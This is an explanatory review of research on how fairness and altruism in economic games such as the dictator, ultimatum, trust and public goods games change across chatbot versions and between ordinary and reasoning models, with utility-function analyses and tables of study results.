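# How fairness and altruism in economic games change between chatbot versions

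## The games, the quantities they measure and what counts as a new version

Experimental economists study fairness and altruism with short games about money. In the simplest, one person receives a sum and decides how much to give to a stranger. Most people give something, although a person who cared only about their own payoff would give nothing. The size of the gift is a rough measure of how much the giver cares about the stranger's payoff. Researchers have recently had chatbots such as ChatGPT play the same games, often with the same instructions that human players read.

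Developers replace their chatbots frequently, and a new version often divides money in economic games differently from the one before it. Researchers disagree about the direction of change. Some results suggest a shift towards even splits, others suggest a shift towards self-interest, and a third reading is that the direction differs by developer. The disagreement arises partly because the games measure different things and partly because one product name can cover several models.

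In this literature, a social preference is the weight that a player's decisions appear to give to other people's payoffs. Economists infer it from choices, an approach called revealed preference, and the inference is only as reliable as the choices are consistent. It implies nothing about the player's inner life. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) say in *What Do LLMs Want?* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not literally want anything, but that training leaves them with behavioural tendencies that resemble preferences.

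### Five games and what people do in them

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum such as $100 with another. The share the dictator gives away is the allocation, and a self-interested dictator gives nothing. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) treats any gift as non-strategic because the recipient cannot respond. The usual human benchmark comes from Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), a meta-study of more than a hundred experiments, which found that people give away about 28% on average and 64% give something.

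That 28% varies with the people and the setting. In *Incentivization matters*, Grech, Nax and Soos rechecked the papers behind Engel's figures, corrected many of the standard errors and reran the regressions. They found that students gave about 12 percentage points less than other dictators, and that recipients in need received about 13 points more.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Game theorists solve the game backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. But Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that people offered 40% on average and that 16% of offers were rejected. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) collect evidence in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*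 that the most common offer is an even split. According to the meta-analyses in *Social preferences across different populations*, most responders refuse offers of a fifth of the sum or less.

In the trust game, an investor starts with a sum and sends any part of it to a banker. The experimenter triples the transfer, and the banker chooses how much to return. A self-interested banker returns nothing, so a self-interested investor sends nothing. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's play with the records of 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who had played economic games on the teaching platform MobLab. The average payoffs imply that human investors sent about $44 of $100. Bankers who held $150 after a $50 investment returned about $59. The same players gave $25.68 of $100 as dictators, a little under Engel's average.

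Trust benchmarks also depend on how an experimenter runs the game. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an analysis of 84 trust experiments, Johnson and Mislin attributed about 40% of the variance in the amount sent to differences in protocol.

In the public goods game that Mei and colleagues used, four players each decide how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, and each then receives half of the pot's total. A player who contributes a dollar gets 50 cents back, and the other three players get $1.50 between them. Each player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, although the group earns the most when everybody contributes everything. The MobLab players contributed about $9, calculated from the reported payoffs and assuming a $20 endowment. Zelmer's meta-analysis of 27 studies, *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, found that contributions rise with the return each player gets per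 dollar contributed, so a benchmark from one version of the game does not transfer to another.

The prisoner's dilemma gives each of two players a choice between cooperating and defecting, which they make at the same time. The MobLab payoffs fit a simple scheme:

- If both cooperate, each gets $400.
- If both defect, each gets $300.
- If only one defects, the defector gets $700 and the cooperator nothing.

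Defecting pays $300 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The game runs for five rounds, and because both players know when it ends, the prediction is that self-interested players will defect in every round. In the first round, 45.1% of people cooperated.

### What a generous move can mean

At least four motives can produce generosity in these games, and they lead to different choices in only some of the games. An altruist values the other player's payoff for its own sake. A player with inequality aversion dislikes unequal payoffs, whoever is ahead. A player concerned with the total payoff wants to maximize the two players' combined sum, regardless of who receives it. A strategically generous player gives because doing so raises their own payoff.

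Some of these motives lead to different choices by the investor in the trust game. If the investor expects nothing back, a player who maximises the total sends all $100, because every dollar sent is tripled. An inequality-averse player sends $25, which leaves both players with $75, and a self-interested player sends nothing. But a self-interested player who expects to get back more than a third of the tripled money will send some as an investment. The amount sent therefore depends on both the investor's concern for the other player and how much the investor expects back.

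*Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes an experiment in which the economist James Cox compared the ordinary trust game with a version in which the recipient could not send anything back. People sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 in the other, so a good part of what looks like trust was giving that expected no return.

Ultimatum offers have the same problem to a greater degree, because a proposer may offer more just to avoid rejection. A proposer who cares only about money but believes that responders refuse $20 or less out of $100 will offer more than $20 and look moderately fair. Against the human players in the MobLab data, an offer of $50 earned a proposer $45.98 on average, because nearly everybody accepted it, while the average human proposer earned only $33.51. Even a proposer with no interest in fairness would therefore have done well to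 split evenly. Mei and colleagues found that the payoff function that best fitted play in the ultimatum game put no weight on the other player's payoff. So when a new chatbot version offers more than the old one did, the increase may reflect a stronger preference for equality or a better forecast of what people reject, and we can't tell which from the offer alone. Comparing the offer with the same version's choices in the dictator game helps, since the recipient there can't reject.

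Responders' choices are easier to interpret in one respect. Refusing $20 costs the responder $20 and the proposer $80, so in a single round neither self-interest nor concern for the combined payoff can explain a refusal. Spite or a dislike of getting less than the proposer can explain it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player chooses whether to cooperate but cannot choose how to divide the money. With the payoffs above, cooperating means giving up $300 so that the other player gains $400. A player who maximises the total always cooperates. An inequality-averse player may cooperate when expecting cooperation, since both would get $400, but will defect when expecting defection, since cooperating would leave them with nothing and the other player with $700. So the choice depends on beliefs about the other player as well as preferences. Over five rounds, self-interest can also motivate cooperation,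 because an early cooperative move may lead the partner to cooperate later. A rise in cooperation from one chatbot version to the next therefore cannot be added to a rise in dictator giving as though both were measured on one scale.

### Three utility functions and one $100 split

Economists turn choices into a weight by assuming a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, and finding the parameters under which the observed choices score best. Three formulas matter here, and they lead to quite different explanations of the same gift from a dictator with $100.

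The simplest is a weighted average of the two payoffs:

b × own + (1 − b) × other

Here b runs from 0 (all weight on the other player) to 1 (pure self-interest). A dictator who keeps k dollars scores 100(1 − b) + (2b − 1)k. If b is above 0.5, the score rises with every dollar kept, so the dictator keeps everything. If b is below 0.5, the dictator gives everything away. At exactly 0.5 every split scores 50, so no value of b makes an even split the single best choice.

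Mei and colleagues report that b = 0.5 best predicts the behaviour of both chatbots they tested, compared with 0.6 for people. For each possible b, they work out the highest score a player could have expected against human partners and measure how far actual play fell short. They then choose the b with the smallest squared shortfall across the games. In the dictator game, the shortfall at b = 0.5 is zero for any choice, including keeping all $100. The estimate therefore depends on the games where the total can grow or shrink, and is best read as a finding about concern for the total. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form does not capture how players divide a fixed sum, and they add a second formula that does.

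That second formula belongs to a family called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Its square-root version is

(b × √own + (1 − b) × √other)²

With square roots, each extra dollar adds less value the more a player already has, so uneven splits become less attractive. The dictator does best when the gain from keeping one more dollar equals the loss from giving one fewer, which happens when the ratio of the amount kept to the amount given is (b / (1 − b))². At b = 0.5 the ratio is 1 and the dictator keeps $50. At b = 0.6 it is 1.5 squared, or 2.25, and the dictator keeps about $69. Engel's average gift of 28% corresponds to b of roughly 0.62. Here a gradual change in the weight b produces a gradual change in the allocation.

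The third formula, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, describes inequality aversion directly:

own − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which oneself is ahead)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. A dictator who keeps k dollars, where k is at least 50, is ahead by 2k − 100 and scores k − β(2k − 100). An even split therefore scores 50 for any β, while keeping everything scores 100 − 100β. That is 51 when β = 0.49, so the dictator keeps everything, and 49 when β = 0.51, so the dictator gives away half.

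| Formula | Parameter | Kept out of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | b = 0.49 | $0 |
| Weighted average | b = 0.50 | any amount |
| Weighted average | b = 0.51 | $100 |
| Square-root (CES) | b = 0.50 | $50 |
| Square-root (CES) | b = 0.60 | $69 |
| Square-root (CES) | b = 0.70 | $84 |
| Fehr–Schmidt | β = 0.49 | $100 |
| Fehr–Schmidt | β = 0.51 | $50 |

As the last two rows show, a shift of 0.02 in β is enough to take a chatbot from keeping everything in one version to splitting evenly in the next. The allocation jumps by 50 percentage points, which looks like a change of character even though β has barely moved. β can also rise from 0.51 to 0.90 without changing the allocation, so two versions that both split evenly may still differ a good deal in how large an incentive it would take to make them split unevenly. Cook and colleagues, who fit Fehr–Schmidt parameters to language models,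 allow for random error in the choices, which makes the change in allocation more gradual, though it can still be steep.

The Fehr–Schmidt parameters also determine when a responder rejects an offer. A responder offered $20 of $100 is behind by $60 and scores 20 − 60α for accepting and zero for refusing, so refusing is better when α exceeds one third. If α is positive, the formula cannot explain a dictator who gives away more than half, because that dictator would both lose money and fall behind. But Einwiller and colleagues found that models from the Grok, Gemini and Llama families frequently gave away most of the money. The weighted average or the CES form, with b below 0.5, describes such a player better.

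### Names and settings

The language model behind ChatGPT changes while the product's name stays the same. A generation is a major release in a developer's line of models, such as GPT-4 after GPT-3.5, and a snapshot is one fixed, dated build. Mei and colleagues use "ChatGPT-4" to mean gpt-4-0314, OpenAI's build of 14 March 2023, and "ChatGPT-3" to mean gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the build of 1 March 2023. They warn that two snapshots with the same name can respond differently to the same question, and they recommend specifying the exact build through the API, the interface that lets programs query a model directly.

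A tier is the size or price class within a generation. Einwiller and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini and claude-3-haiku, both small and cheap members of their generations. Comparing versions is harder when their sizes also differ. The six models in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiments include Meta's Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3, but the 3.2 model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the 3.3 model has 70 billion. If they divide money differently, size is at least as plausible an explanation as the release. Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, which Cook and colleagues include, are easier to compare because both have 24 billion parameters, though the newer one follows instructions better.

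A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Cook and colleagues also examined Microsoft's Phi 4 family, which contains an ordinary model and two reasoning variants, all with 14 billion parameters. Araujo and Uhlig capped most models' answers at 200 tokens (word fragments) but had to allow 2,000 for their DeepSeek reasoning model. When a developer's new flagship is a reasoning model and its predecessor was not, a change in generosity between them could come from the reasoning, the newer training data or something else.

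Many of the differences between versions come from post-training. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had tuned either of the two models they studied for games of this sort, but post-training could still affect play indirectly. If raters prefer answers that sound considerate, a model may learn to give such answers when asked how to divide $100. Cook and colleagues suspect a bias of this kind towards answers that look socially desirable.

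Researchers themselves control the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Mei and colleagues kept OpenAI's default for the games, "You are a helpful assistant." Araujo and Uhlig used theirs to require a fixed format with a rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to distribute. Longer system prompts can shift the allocation considerably.

Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters the answer. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each token according to the probabilities it assigns, and lower temperatures favour the most likely token more strongly. Suppose a chatbot's answer to the dictator game is a single token, $50 with probability 60% and $0 with probability 40%. At a temperature of 1, it gives $30 on average. At 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and the average rises to about $35. Close to zero, it gives $50 every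 time. Two studies of the same snapshot can therefore report different generosity only because they used different temperatures. Mei and colleagues used a temperature of 1, as did Einwiller and colleagues.

Thirty answers from one snapshot of a chatbot resemble one person answering thirty times, whereas a human average is taken over many different people. The spread of the chatbot's answers therefore measures the randomness of a single model, not how much people in a population differ.

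Researchers do not normally pay the chatbots. Mei and colleagues say that they cannot and that the payoffs are fictitious, so they ask the model how it would behave. In the corrected dictator data, Grech and colleagues found that people gave about 8 percentage points less when experimenters paid out every choice than when no money depended on the choice. A chatbot's hypothetical gift is therefore more fairly compared with what people give when no money is at stake, which is somewhat more than they give when it is. The chatbot's partner is often hypothetical too. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) analysed 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount people sent changed significantly when they played against a simulated counterpart.

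## The view that newer chatbots divide more evenly

The clearest early evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's replacement of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 gave away an average of $35.20 out of $100, while GPT-4 always gave $50. Mei and colleagues made the comparison in 2023 and published the final version in 2024 as *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. Both models are now several generations old, so the study is mostly of historical interest. But we can still use it to check whether the change in one game also appears in the others, because the same two snapshots played every game.

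### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Each model played each role in 30 separate sessions, and Mei and colleagues left out unusable answers. In the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, they excluded 12.67% of GPT-3.5's answers and 1.33% of GPT-4's, so the older model's averages come from somewhat fewer than 30 choices.

The figures below are averages, except for the most common answer in the third row and the percentages in the last row. The public goods contributions and GPT-4's two trust figures are calculated from the payoffs that Mei and colleagues report.

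| Choice | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift, out of $100 | $35.20 | $50.00 |
| Ultimatum offer, out of $100 | $45.20 | $50.00 |
| Lowest acceptable ultimatum offer (most common answer) | $30 | $1 |
| Trust game investment, out of $100 | $36.30 | $46.10 |
| Banker's return, out of $150 | $112.50 | $89.20 |
| Public goods contribution, out of $20 | $11.20 | $10.30 |
| First-round cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 76.7% | 91.7% |

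Four of the seven rows fit the view well. GPT-4 gave more as a dictator, offered more as a proposer, invested more and cooperated more often than the earlier version. It was also more generous than the MobLab players, who gave $25.68 as dictators and cooperated in 45.1% of first rounds.

GPT-3.5 gave $10 more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the split, than in the dictator game, where they can't. People show a similar pattern. GPT-4 gave $50 in both games, so the risk of rejection can't explain its even split in the dictator game.

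The prisoner's dilemma has no halfway option, so a habit of answering "half" to every question about money cannot explain why GPT-4 cooperated more than GPT-3.5 in that game. But GPT-4's cooperation was conditional. When the other player defected in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated switched to defection. By the third round, 25 of 30 GPT-4 sessions were cooperating again, compared with 14 of 30 for GPT-3.5, even though the other player had kept defecting.

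The other rows are harder to reconcile with growing altruism. GPT-3.5 contributed slightly more to the common pot than GPT-4, and its partners each gained $10.10 on average, compared with $9.69 for GPT-4's partners. The gap is bigger in the trust game. After a $50 investment, GPT-3.5 as banker left the investor with $162.50 and itself with $37.50, while GPT-4 left the investor with about $139 and itself with $61. GPT-4 was therefore less generous than GPT-3.5 but divided the money more evenly. Returning $50 would have left both players with $100, and the average human banker came closer to that split than either chatbot.

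As a responder, GPT-4 most often gave $1 as the lowest offer it would accept, although a second cluster of answers was at $50. Fewer than a fifth of people would accept $1. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder who accepts $1 out of $100 is $98 behind and scores 1 − 98α, so α can't be much above 0.01. GPT-4 therefore showed almost no dislike of being behind in these sessions, while its even split as a dictator requires a β of at least 0.5. Accepting $1 makes sense for a player who cares about the total payoff or only about its own, but not for one who wants equal payoffs.

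### A higher average and a narrower spread

In the dictator game, GPT-4 gave $50 every time, which was more than GPT-3.5 gave on average. GPT-3.5's gifts ranged from $20 to $80, with a standard deviation of $13.50, so in some sessions it gave away well over half the money.

A simple identity separates the two changes. The average squared distance from an even split equals

(average gift − 50)² + (standard deviation)²

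When GPT-3.5 plays the dictator, its mean squared distance from an even split is 14.8² + 13.5², or about 219 + 182. The first term comes from its low average offer and makes up 55% of the total, and the second comes from the spread of its offers and makes up 45%. In the ultimatum game the same calculation gives 4.8² + 12.1², or about 23 + 146, so the spread accounts for 86%. Most of GPT-4's movement towards even offers in that game came from offering more consistent amounts, and only a little came from offering more on average.

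That regularity benefits human responders. The average offer rose by less than $5 between the two versions, but Mei and colleagues calculate that responders would have received an average of $32.79 from GPT-3.5 and $45.98 from GPT-4. The difference is larger because people reject many offers of $30 or $40, and an occasional offer of $70 does not make up for it. GPT-4 also earned more by always offering $50. A narrower spread of offers can therefore leave both players better off even if the proposer cares no more about the responder.

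Thirty identical answers do not prove that GPT-4 always gave half. If it had a one-in-ten chance of giving some other amount, it would still split the money evenly 30 times in a row about 4% of the time. But Mei and colleagues also tried telling the model that a game host was present, asking it to explain its choices, and assigning it occupations such as journalist and investment fund manager. As a dictator, it still gave $50.

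GPT-4 usually chose half in most of the games. Its most common investment and its most common contribution to the public good were both half the endowment. As a banker, it returned either the investment plus half the profit or half of everything it held. Neither rule equalises the players' payoffs after a $50 investment, because the investor has also kept $50. GPT-4 seems to have halved whatever sum the game presented, which only sometimes produced equal payoffs.

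### The weight on the other player's payoff

Mei and colleagues estimated b = 0.5 for both models. At that value, the weighted-average formula gives every split of a fixed sum the same score, so the estimate can't distinguish the two versions in a constant-sum game. It fits GPT-3.5's gift of $35.20 as well as GPT-4's $50.

A second method that Mei and colleagues used shows the problem. They estimated b for each game with a multinomial logit, a model in which a player is more likely to pick options with higher scores. For the dictator game, the estimates are 0.509 for GPT-3.5 and 0.500 for GPT-4, with overlapping confidence intervals. At b = 0.5, a dictator in this model chooses among all the splits at random, which is a poor description of a chatbot that always chose $50.

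With the square-root formula, the dictator estimates become 0.582 for GPT-3.5 and 0.500 for GPT-4, and their intervals no longer overlap. A dictator with b = 0.582 would keep about $66, close to the $64.80 that GPT-3.5 kept.

In the banker's role, which is also a constant-sum choice, the estimated weight on the chatbot's own payoff rises from 0.300 for GPT-3.5 to 0.395 for GPT-4, whereas in the dictator's role it falls. GPT-4's weight is closer to 0.5 in both roles, but greater altruism alone would have lowered it in both. The square-root estimates therefore fit a shift towards even division better than a general rise in altruism.

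### What an even split can mean

GPT-3.5 did not give about a third in every study. Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, had it play the dictator game and found that it tended towards fairness more than human participants did. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, describe this result as a tendency to give away half. If GPT-3.5 already gave half under Brookins and DeBacker's instructions, there was little room for a later version to divide the money more evenly.

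Mei and colleagues produced a similar change in GPT-3.5 by adding "Please explain your choice" to the dictator prompt. Its average gift rose from $35.20 to $46.20, and $50 became its most common answer. GPT-4 stayed at $50, so the difference between the versions shrank from $14.80 to $3.80.

To find out why the splits were even, Dodivers and Rafai repeated Brookins and DeBacker's experiment but multiplied each donation by a factor, so that a dollar given up could be worth more or less than a dollar to the recipient. This separates inequality aversion, altruism and focal points, which all predict a $50 donation in the ordinary game. A focal point is an answer that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, as half does when someone asks how to divide $100.

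Suppose the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar given. A dictator who chooses half as a focal point gives $50 whatever m is. A dictator with strong enough inequality aversion gives 100 / (1 + m) dollars, which leaves both players with the same amount. An altruist gives more when giving does more good. With the square-root formula and b = 0.5, for instance, the best gift is 100m / (1 + m) dollars. The values of m in this table are illustrative.

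| Value to the recipient of each dollar given | Focal point | Inequality aversion | Altruism (square-root form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $50 | $67 | $33 |
| $1 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $3 | $50 | $25 | $75 |

Dodivers and Rafai concluded that GPT-3.5's donations reflected a focal point and should not count as fairness. The decisions of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, were more consistent with altruism than with inequality aversion.

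This is the best evidence that a newer version became more altruistic, because a habit of answering "half" would not produce gifts that vary with what they are worth. It fits less well with the claim that newer versions divide more evenly, since the altruist in the last row of the table ends up with $25 and the recipient with $225. The pattern is also the reverse of the one in Mei and colleagues' data, where GPT-4 was the version that kept answering "half". Since the work compares only one older and one newer model, it can't show whether later releases continued in the same direction.

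### Larger models and newer models

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, tested eight models from three developers. Each model played 1,200 games as a dictator choosing between two options. In one game, it could take 400 points and leave the other player 200, or take 200 and leave the other player 600. Leng and Yuan used a regression to estimate how strongly four considerations predicted each model's choices: its own payoff, its lead over the other player, the gap between the two payoffs and their total.

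Higher-capacity GPT and Mistral models put less weight on their own payoff and more on the total payoff, while higher-capacity Llama models, made by Meta, were more self-interested. Leng and Yuan suspect that the GPT and Mistral pattern comes from better alignment with human preferences, and that Meta's training made its models more goal-oriented, but they did not test either explanation.

Greater concern for the total can lead to less even division. In the example above, the second option has the larger total, 800 points against 600, but also the larger gap, 400 points against 200. A dictator who picks it earns less and makes the payoffs less equal. Leng and Yuan quote a chatbot that picked this option and described it as leaning "more towards equity", so a chatbot's stated reason is not a reliable guide to whether its choice was even. Dislike of unequal payoffs was fairly strong in Llama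 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, but overall it was weaker than self-interest or concern for the total.

"Capacity" here means either a larger size or a newer version, and only the second is relevant to changes between generations. Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters and Mistral 7B has 7.3 billion, so any difference in self-interest could come from size. Size is easier to separate from version in the Llama models, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 both have a 70-billion-parameter version, but that family became less generous. Of the two favourable trends, only the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 compares generations, and Mei and colleagues measured the same step.

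Leng and Yuan found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B put more weight on the total payoff, and much less on their own, when the prompt placed the other player in the same group as the model. In some games, the groups were based only on a colour drawn from an envelope. A fixed rule of splitting evenly would not predict this difference between groups, which looks more like a social preference.

### Ten models in 2026

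In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested newer models, including some from late 2025. They had ten models play dictator and proposer with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and asked each model 150 times for every combination of game, sum and starting wealth.

The wording came from an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in Northeast India and published in 2011. Its instructions explain at some length that a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible should offer the minimum. Andersen and colleagues included this advice to get low offers, and their human proposers offered only about 19%. A chatbot's offer under these instructions therefore reflects both its concern for the other player and its willingness to disregard advice.

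Five models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the largest sum), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K1.5, generally gave more as dictators. Only OpenAI and Google have successive versions on the list; Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet are different tiers. Polachek and colleagues name GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the API identifiers they list belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so those two labels may be wrong.

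The next table averages their results over the five sums, with equal weight for each.

| Model | Gift as dictator | Offer in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |

The right-hand column supports the view that newer chatbots divide more evenly. OpenAI's offers rose from 22% with GPT-4 to 45% with GPT-5.1, and Google's rose from almost nothing to 37%, despite advice to offer as little as possible. The offers also became less sensitive to wording. When Polachek and colleagues added a second reminder to respond as a human would, GPT-4's offers rose by 15 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 5, while GPT-5.1's hardly changed. With 20 rupees to divide, GPT-5.1 offered 49.7% on average, and its offers were almost always close to half.

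The dictator column does not show the same trend. Gifts from OpenAI's models rose sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as they did in Mei and colleagues' sessions, then fell to 34% with GPT-5.1. With 2,000 rupees at stake, GPT-5.1 offered 43% when the other player could refuse and gave 13% when they could not. Much of its apparent fairness as a proposer could therefore come from predicting which offers people will reject. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a similar gap, although it gave more than its predecessor in both games.

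GPT-4 gave 49% to its partner in the dictator game, where the partner has no say, but offered only 22% in the ultimatum game, where the partner can punish it by rejecting the offer. Neither altruism nor self-interest explains this pattern. Polachek and colleagues read it as a failure to tell the two games apart. The advice in the instructions may instead have had more effect in the ultimatum game, which includes a full paragraph on why the responder should accept any offer, while the dictator game has only two sentences of advice.

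The spread of dictator gifts did not keep narrowing across OpenAI's models either. Calculated from the reported standard errors, the standard deviation of GPT-4's gifts was 2 to 7 percentage points at each sum, while that of GPT-5.1's was 12 to 24 points. Both models' figures combine two levels of starting wealth, so part of the spread in each may come from differences in the prompt.

On balance, the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 looks more like a shift to always giving half than a rise in altruism. GPT-4 stopped giving either more or less than half, and as a banker it returned less than GPT-3.5 did. Its greater cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the responsiveness of GPT-4o's gifts are evidence against this reading, though cooperation also depends on what a player expects from its partner. In later models, the movement towards half is clearest in ultimatum offers, where generosity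 and caution are hardest to tell apart.

Even splits are far from universal. Einwiller and colleagues and Cook and colleagues also found many of them, but Gu, in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, reports ultimatum proposals of 30% to 47% from five consumer chatbots, and Araujo and Uhlig describe an "altruistic mode" in which a model gives away considerably more than half. A model can also answer consistently without always choosing half. In Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 200 rupees and exactly a fifth of 2,000 rupees, in all 300 answers for each amount.

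## The view that newer chatbots have become more self-interested

Many recent flagship chatbots are reasoning models, and according to this view, reasoning makes them less generous. A model that works through a game step by step can find the move that earns it the most, and may then choose it. An ordinary model answers immediately, relying on habits of sharing from its post-training. If this is right, gifts and cooperation should fall as developers replace ordinary models with reasoning models.

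Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested the idea with a simple public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each and either keep them all or put them all into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits evenly among the four. As in the MobLab game, each player gets back only half of their own contribution, so a self-interested player keeps the 100 points, even though all four would have 200 if everybody contributed.

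### Ordinary and reasoning models in single-round games

Li and Shirado compared an ordinary model with a reasoning model from each of four developers and ran every game 100 times per model. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who then receives 200. Cooperating therefore leaves a player 100 points worse off, whatever the partner does.

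| Model | Dictator's gift | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributions to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
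| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model was less generous in all 12 comparisons, but the gap varied widely. In the two cooperation games, Google's reasoning model had a cooperation rate more than 90 percentage points below that of its ordinary model, while the gaps for Anthropic's models were 4 and 6 points. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can defect without extended reasoning.

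The dictator results are milder. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials, and its average and standard deviation (18.3 points) exactly match what giving half in all the others would produce. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a β close to 0.5 with some random error would produce this pattern, so the change from GPT-4o may reflect only a small shift in β. The other three reasoning models gave between 28% and 32%, less than ordinary chatbots but close to Engel's average of 28% for people.

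The results on punishment fit this view less well. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer DeepSeek-V3 would accept was 10% on average, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-R1. A player who only wanted points would accept any offer above zero. In another game, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials. o1 did so much less often, but it still gave up points for no material benefit in 59% of trials.

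### Holding the model fixed

Most of these pairs do not isolate the effect of reasoning. Because the releases were close, Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share training data and algorithms, but OpenAI introduced o1 seven months after GPT-4o. Only the Claude pair is one model with a setting switched on and off, and its cooperation fell only slightly.

Li and Shirado also held GPT-4o fixed and changed the prompt. It contributed to the public good in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote out 15 reasoning steps. Most of the drop had appeared by five or six steps. One of the sequences it generated ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", although the instructions set no such goal. In a separate test, they asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again, which cut cooperation by 57.7%. Nearly all the first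 answers were cooperative, so a tendency to change answers on request would also reduce cooperation. Repeating the test with uncooperative first answers would separate the two explanations.

Later comparisons give the view less support. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking. Cooperation hardly differed between the two Gemini settings. The biggest difference was between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, where R1 cooperated more, the opposite of what Li and Shirado found. DeepSeek has released more than one version under each name, so the two studies may not have tested the same models.

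In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied how much a single model reasoned. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. The experimenter multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the result among its members. Members of one group could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

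| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model, and only Llama matched the 18.3 tokens contributed by human players in the experiment that inspired the design. When o1-mini kept its tokens, its explanations often cited the payoff-maximising logic that the view predicts. But o3-mini contributed more than the older o1-mini at every effort level, and its contributions rose with reasoning effort. These figures are uncertain because each model had only five runs, except o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which had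 one each. In the high-effort o3-mini run, players earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, so they must have spent a good deal on punishment.

### When cooperation pays

Self-interest can also favour cooperation when a game is repeated. Li and Shirado had groups of four play their public goods game for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time throughout and earned 740 points, while all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932. (These figures appear to be a group's combined gain over what it started with, which can't exceed 4,000.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. If o1 was maximising its payoff, it was doing so for each round separately rather than for the whole game.

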